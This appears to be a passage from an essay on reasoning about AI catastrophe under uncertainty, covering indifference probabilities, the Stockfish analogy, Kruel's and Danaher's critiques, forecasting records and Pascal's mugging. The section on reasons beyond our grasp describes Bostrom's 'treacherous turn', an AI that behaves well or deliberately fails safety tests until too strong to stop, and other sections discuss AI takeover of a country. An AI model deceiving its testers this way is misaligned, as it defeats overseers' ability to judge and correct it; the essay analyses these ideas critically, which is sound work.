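If we give each possible effect of AI the same chance because we have no reason to favor any of them, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the effects. The faces of a die give us an obvious way to divide its outcomes, but the effects of AI have no equivalent, so we can't work out their probabilities from ignorance alone.

| How someone divides the outcomes | Chance of human extinction |
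|---|---|
| Extinction or no extinction | 50% |
| Extinction, survival in misery, or survival in comfort | 33% |
| Number of survivors, from 0 to 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion |
| Each of 8 billion people lives or dies, like separate coin tosses | 1 in a number with 2.4 billion digits |
| Every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms | Almost 100%, since hardly any arrangement contains living people |

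Every row is based on the same ignorance, yet the answers range from almost impossible to almost certain. Anyone who prefers the first row to the fourth must know something about how people might die, such as that a disaster which kills one person would probably threaten others too. That knowledge justifies their choice, rather than the even spread.

The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose all we know is that curing aging would take a superintelligence between 1 and 100 years. If we spread the probability evenly over the years, the chance of a cure within ten years is 9%. But we could express the same ignorance as a speed, and say that the machine would complete between 1% and 100% of the work each year. If we spread the probability evenly over the speeds instead, the chance is 91%.

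We can give each face of a die an equal chance because we know that the faces are alike and that nobody can control the throw. We have no comparable knowledge about AI. For a forecaster who knows little, giving a wide range of probabilities is more honest than saying 50%, but the ends of that range also have to come from evidence.

### Predicting the result without the moves

A better argument for expecting a greater intelligence to succeed doesn't rely on ignorance alone. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, give it on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in answer to the question *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* If they played chess against the program Stockfish 17, they couldn't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play at least as well as Stockfish. But they could easily predict that it would win.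 They conclude that the smarter an AI system is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal.

A novice can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves, even though the moves decide who wins. Suppose the novice writes down a probability for each move Stockfish might make next, and a second program picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The novice now has the same expectations about the next move of both programs. But a surprising move by Stockfish probably means the novice has missed something, while a surprising move by the random program is probably a blunder. The novice should therefore expect to lose to Stockfish but can hope to beat the random program.

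The argument refutes a broad reading of step 1, since we can sometimes foresee what a greater intelligence will achieve without foreseeing how. However, the prediction about Stockfish depends on four things we know:

- **The goal.** Stockfish selects moves that lead to checkmate.
- **The game can be won.** In noughts and crosses, a careful novice would get a draw.
- **The track record.** Stockfish has beaten strong players again and again.
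- **The resources.** Both sides start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had only its king, it could never win, because a king can't give checkmate alone.

Chess also lets us examine how far skill can make up for missing resources, because a stronger player can start with fewer pieces. The forum post estimates that DeepMind's program AlphaZero, rated about 3,500, would play at about 1,500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily. This estimate comes from treating each pawn's worth of material as about 200 rating points, not from a test.

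Programs built to play with missing pieces have since done surprisingly well. In *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the team behind the chess program Leela describes a test in which 19 strong players faced its bots. The players mostly had an extra rook, and had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. The team writes that for decades people would have said a master with an extra rook would obviously win, but that this is "no longer guaranteed". Another player graphed a similar bot's results in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* and found that it overcomes its handicap more often than not.

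These results suggest that skill can make up for a larger loss of material than experienced players used to think. They don't test the estimate for AlphaZero directly, because the handicaps differ and engineers trained the bots specially for handicap games. Skill still can't make up for every handicap. According to *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026), the strongest grandmasters can beat one of these bots even in fast games, though average grandmasters can't.

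The forum post also argues that a superintelligence's methods might be less strange than Vinge feared. AlphaZero learned chess in less than a day without seeing any human games, and then mostly played openings that people had used for centuries. Experts can understand most of its moves. The post therefore predicts that a superintelligence advising on how to make paper clips would recommend familiar things, such as good equipment, cheap metal and factories near a source of energy.

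One reply to the post compares chess with simpler and richer games. The best play in noughts and crosses holds no surprises, chess programs have found a few new ideas, and the best Go programs have surprised experts more. Since the real world is richer than Go, a superintelligence might surprise us even more. Three games are not many to extrapolate from, and a surprising method can still fail. But the comparison weakens any prediction that machines will only do what people do, slightly better.

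### Aging, a country and a better AI

The four conditions hold to very different degrees outside chess.

| | Is the goal known? | Can it be reached? | Track record | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a novice at chess | Yes | Yes | Countless games | Equal pieces |
| Curing aging | Yes, if the system pursues the goal people set | Unknown | No cure for anyone | Laboratories and long trials |
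| Taking over a country | Unknown | Yes, people have done it | None for AI | Probably few at the start |
| Building a better AI | Yes, where people can measure "better" | Yes, at least for the next few models | Good, with human help | Chips, while the owners provide them |

Nobody knows whether aging has a cure, so we can't be as confident of finding one as we are that Stockfish will win at chess. A lack of resources, including observations, is also a problem. Nielsen argues that even someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power couldn't work out by thought alone that human bodies use DNA, though they might at best work out that DNA is possible. Evolution could have gone differently, so observation is needed to find out what happened. This need can limit progress in any field that depends on such accidents of history, including climate science and psychology.

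Nielsen expects thinking to achieve more where people already have very accurate theories. Researchers discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, mostly by thinking about ideas others had published. Nielsen expects that many similar discoveries can still be made from existing theories. In such fields, it is reasonable to predict that a better mind will find something important, even if nobody can say what.

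People have taken over countries, so that goal is reachable, but most of those who succeeded already commanded soldiers or a large movement. The chess argument also assumes that a future AI system would try to take over, which is one of the main things people disagree about. Predicting that it would succeed at whatever it tries doesn't settle whether it would try. Unlike chess players, its opponents can also call for help, change the rules or cut the power. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a hostile AI system would win as one of three questions the book doesn't conclusively settle.

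Building a better AI is the case most like chess. Companies have produced better models year after year, AI now does part of the work, and tests show whether a new model is an improvement. So it is reasonable to predict that a more capable AI system, working with people who have enough chips, will help produce a better one, even if nobody can predict the design. But that prediction covers only the next improvement, and there is no track record for the long series of improvements that an intelligence explosion would need.

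### The demand for evidence

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), Alexander Kruel, a blogger who criticizes forecasts of AI catastrophe, objected to a basic argument for the risk from an intelligence explosion: that we don't know what a superhuman intelligence could come up with. In his view, people who accept this argument treat intelligence as a kind of horn of plenty, and he asked what evidence shows that intelligence yields so much.

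Kruel compared intelligence to a searchlight that helps people find things nobody has thought of. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may also be further away. For an intelligence explosion, the light's reach would have to grow faster than the gaps between discoveries, which is much the same condition as a returns parameter above 1. He also pointed out that a superintelligence would face the unknown too, and complained that people ask what it might discover but never how it would know where to look.

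His examples are weaker than his question. He observed that artificial flight has never clearly surpassed natural flight, because a harpy eagle can snatch heavy prey from a mountainside and a Boeing 747 can't. But airlines wanted planes that could carry hundreds of people across oceans, which no bird does, and those planes changed the world without matching the eagle. A commenter added that materials behave differently at different sizes, so an ant a thousand times larger couldn't lift twenty times its weight.

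Kruel also asked why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero had done so by 2017, as a later commenter noted, with some reservations about the phrase "teach itself". The discoveries of 2026 are further evidence that machine intelligence produces useful results, at least in mathematics and in finding software flaws. None of this shows results on the scale an intelligence explosion would require, so Kruel's demand still applies to the largest claims.

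But Kruel also needs evidence for doubting that the probability of an intelligence explosion is easily above 1%, since a low estimate requires it as much as a high one does. One of his reasons was that astronomers see no sign of runaway machines using up the resources of other galaxies. But they also see no sign of friendly machines or of any other expanding civilization. This could be because technological civilizations are very rare, in which case we would learn little about the machines they build.

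### Reasons beyond our grasp

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the law lecturer John Danaher compares an argument about AI with one about God. Some philosophers argue that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, such as that of a deer caught in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. This suffering seems pointless, they say, so it probably is, and God probably doesn't exist. Skeptical theists answer that humans understand too little to judge whether suffering is pointless, because God may have reasons we cannot grasp.

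Critics of Bostrom suggested testing an AI system's safety by keeping it in a sealed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom answered that a dangerous system might behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he called a "treacherous turn". It might even fail tests on purpose to look harmless. Danaher points out that Bostrom and the skeptical theists both appeal to a superior mind to argue against inferring how things are from how they seem.

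Such an appeal can be used to dismiss any reassuring evidence, because a system that passes a safety test may be deceiving us. Danaher observes that, by this reasoning, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz program Watson could already have been superintelligent and waiting to act. He draws two rival conclusions without choosing between them. One is that this is absurd, and Bostrom should drop or revise the idea. The other is that Bostrom is right and we should worry far more than he does, to the point of stopping all AI research.

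Simple arithmetic suggests that neither conclusion is right as it stands. Suppose ten of every hundred AI systems are dangerous, and every safe system passes the test. If the test catches eight of the dangerous ones, 92 systems pass and only two of them are dangerous, so a pass lowers the risk from 10% to about 2%. If all the dangerous systems can fool the test, all 100 pass and the risk is still 10%. Successful deception therefore makes the test worthless, but passing it is never evidence that a system is dangerous. The initial 10% estimate has to come from other evidence, such as how people built the system and what they can see inside it. For Watson, that evidence made secret superintelligence extremely unlikely.

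An appeal to unknowable reasons can also undermine other arguments made by the person who relies on it. Danaher reports an objection to skeptical theism from the philosopher Rob Lovering, who argues that every argument for God's existence relies on some claim about what God would or would not do. Someone who says we can't know God's reasons therefore loses those arguments too. A similar objection applies to AI. If we can't understand a superintelligence's reasons at all, we can't predict that it will deceive its makers or seize resources. We can't count on the benefits either, since an apparent benefit might be part of a plan that harms us later.

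Bostrom can answer that he claims only partial ignorance. In his view, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so we can predict roughly what a superintelligence would aim for, but not the methods it would use. That is consistent, and it matches what a novice knows about Stockfish. But then his critics can make general predictions too. They could argue that a system must discover that deception is useful before it becomes good at it, which gives testers a chance to catch it. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be such a moment but thinks the system could quickly hide it. We could settle this disagreement with evidence about how real systems learn, but not by appealing to reasons beyond our grasp.

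### "I can't imagine how"

People who reject incredible forecasts often make the opposite mistake of concluding that a machine won't do something because they can't imagine how it would. Kruel comes close to this when he argues that an AI system without advanced nanotechnology would depend on slow human industry. He expects his opponents to reply that it might use something nobody has thought of, and he asks, "But what, magic?"

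Nielsen quotes an investor who complained that people worried about AI never describe convincingly how things will go wrong. He argues that the complaint is unfair. By definition, people can't describe in detail a route to catastrophe that requires superhuman intelligence, and publishing a convincing recipe for one that doesn't would be dangerous. The missing details are therefore only weak evidence against the danger. They aren't evidence for it either, because a baseless fear would be just as vague.

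Many real things would also have sounded absurd to someone who had never encountered them. Nielsen's example is fire, which keeps itself going, turns almost anything it touches to char and can destroy an area the size of a country. He adds that people make a similar mistake about whether there is hope when they confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". In the 1970s, for example, many people expected population growth to end in disaster, but better farming, birth control and the move to cities mostly prevented that disaster.

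Computer chess shows how much the date matters in a prediction about what computers cannot do. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet AI researchers $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978. *Chess and Informatics* reports that he won the final match 4.5–1.5, losing one game. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so Levy would have been wrong to bet that no computer would ever beat him.

Examples like these are easy to collect, and so are examples of the opposite kind. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the 20th century. In 1993 Vinge acknowledged the complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like his for thirty years. People are also more likely to remember the experts who called something impossible shortly before it happened than the many who were right. A fair comparison has to use forecasts recorded before the result was known.

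The Forecasting Research Institute collected such forecasts in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Williams reports that AI reached that score in July 2025. He contrasts this forecast with a 2021 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, which described AI up to 2026 and has held up surprisingly well.

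One miss doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly wrong, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But it favors people who expected faster progress. Someone who had given the gold medal a 30% chance made the actual result 13 times as likely. Kokotajlo's success also casts doubt on step 1 of the argument from ignorance, because he foresaw a good deal about AI five years ahead. (Most of that was about systems weaker than the ones Vinge had in mind.)

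Failing to think of a method can be evidence that none exists, if people have searched well. Suppose a method is as likely to exist as not. If researchers had a 90% chance of finding it if it existed, and they didn't find it, the chance that it exists drops from 50% to about 9%. If they had only a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that it exists barely changes, to about 49%. Inventors tried for centuries to build a machine that runs forever without fuel, and their failure was evidence that it was impossible even before physicists explained why. A blogger's failure to think, in one afternoon, of a way for an AI system to take over a country is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

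Natural processes have also produced some of the possible arrangements of matter. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a new kind of ice that is solid at room temperature freezes all the oceans. Nielsen reports a common argument that if such ice could exist, colliding molecules in the sea would have formed it long ago. He finds this reassuring about accidents but less reassuring about deliberate design, because a chemist could build an arrangement too complicated to have formed by chance.

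### Acting on an unknown probability

A precaution can be worth its cost even if the catastrophe is unlikely, and people can often agree that it is without agreeing on the probability. For example, people who disagree about the chance of a $10 billion accident may still agree that a precaution that would halve that chance is worth its cost.

| Cost of the precaution | Probability at which it starts to pay |
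|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| $100 million | 2% |
| $1 billion | 20% |

Two engineers who put the chance of the accident at 1% and 15% should both pay for the first precaution, and neither should pay for the third. They need to settle their disagreement only to decide on the second. When nobody can narrow the range of estimates, cheap or reversible precautions have an advantage, as do measures that produce better evidence, such as testing. "Take AI risk seriously" could mean any row of the table, and an argument for the first row may not be strong enough to justify the last.

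Nielsen objects to asking for a single "probability of doom", because the outcome depends on what people do. He has heard people at AI companies use the phrase as though their own choices couldn't change the number. To decide whether to take a precaution, we need to know how much it would lower the risk. A good enough warning may also prevent the disaster it predicts, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the warning was mistaken.

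This kind of reasoning can seem to justify anything. Yudkowsky called the problem "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it wise to believe in God. In one version, a stranger asks you for $10 and says that otherwise he will use secret powers to kill a quadrillion people. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion. Multiplying that chance by the number of people gives an expected loss of 1,000 lives, so it seems you should pay. If you say the chance is a million times smaller, he can threaten a million times as many people.

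There are two problems with paying. The stranger can easily name a bigger number, and doing so makes his story less believable, so the probability should fall as the threat grows. A second stranger could also threaten to kill even more people if you do pay. If a threat only had to be possible for you to obey it, you would have to obey both strangers, which you can't do. Similarly, we can't rule out that building advanced AI will kill everyone, or that failing to build it will leave us helpless against a plague it could have stopped. Someone who acts on whatever can't be ruled out has as much reason to speed AI up as to halt it.

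Small probabilities can justify precautions when there is evidence for them. Airlines spend heavily to prevent fatal crashes, which happen on fewer than one flight in a million, and this isn't a case of Pascal's mugging because the figure comes from millions of flights. Danaher thinks that an infinitesimal chance of human extinction shouldn't count, but that a chance of 5 or 10% might be enough to act on. Anyone who gives such a figure for AI should explain where it comes from, such as how systems behave in tests or how an attack might work. Others can then check that evidence and argue for a higher or lower number, which they can't do if the only reason given is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do.
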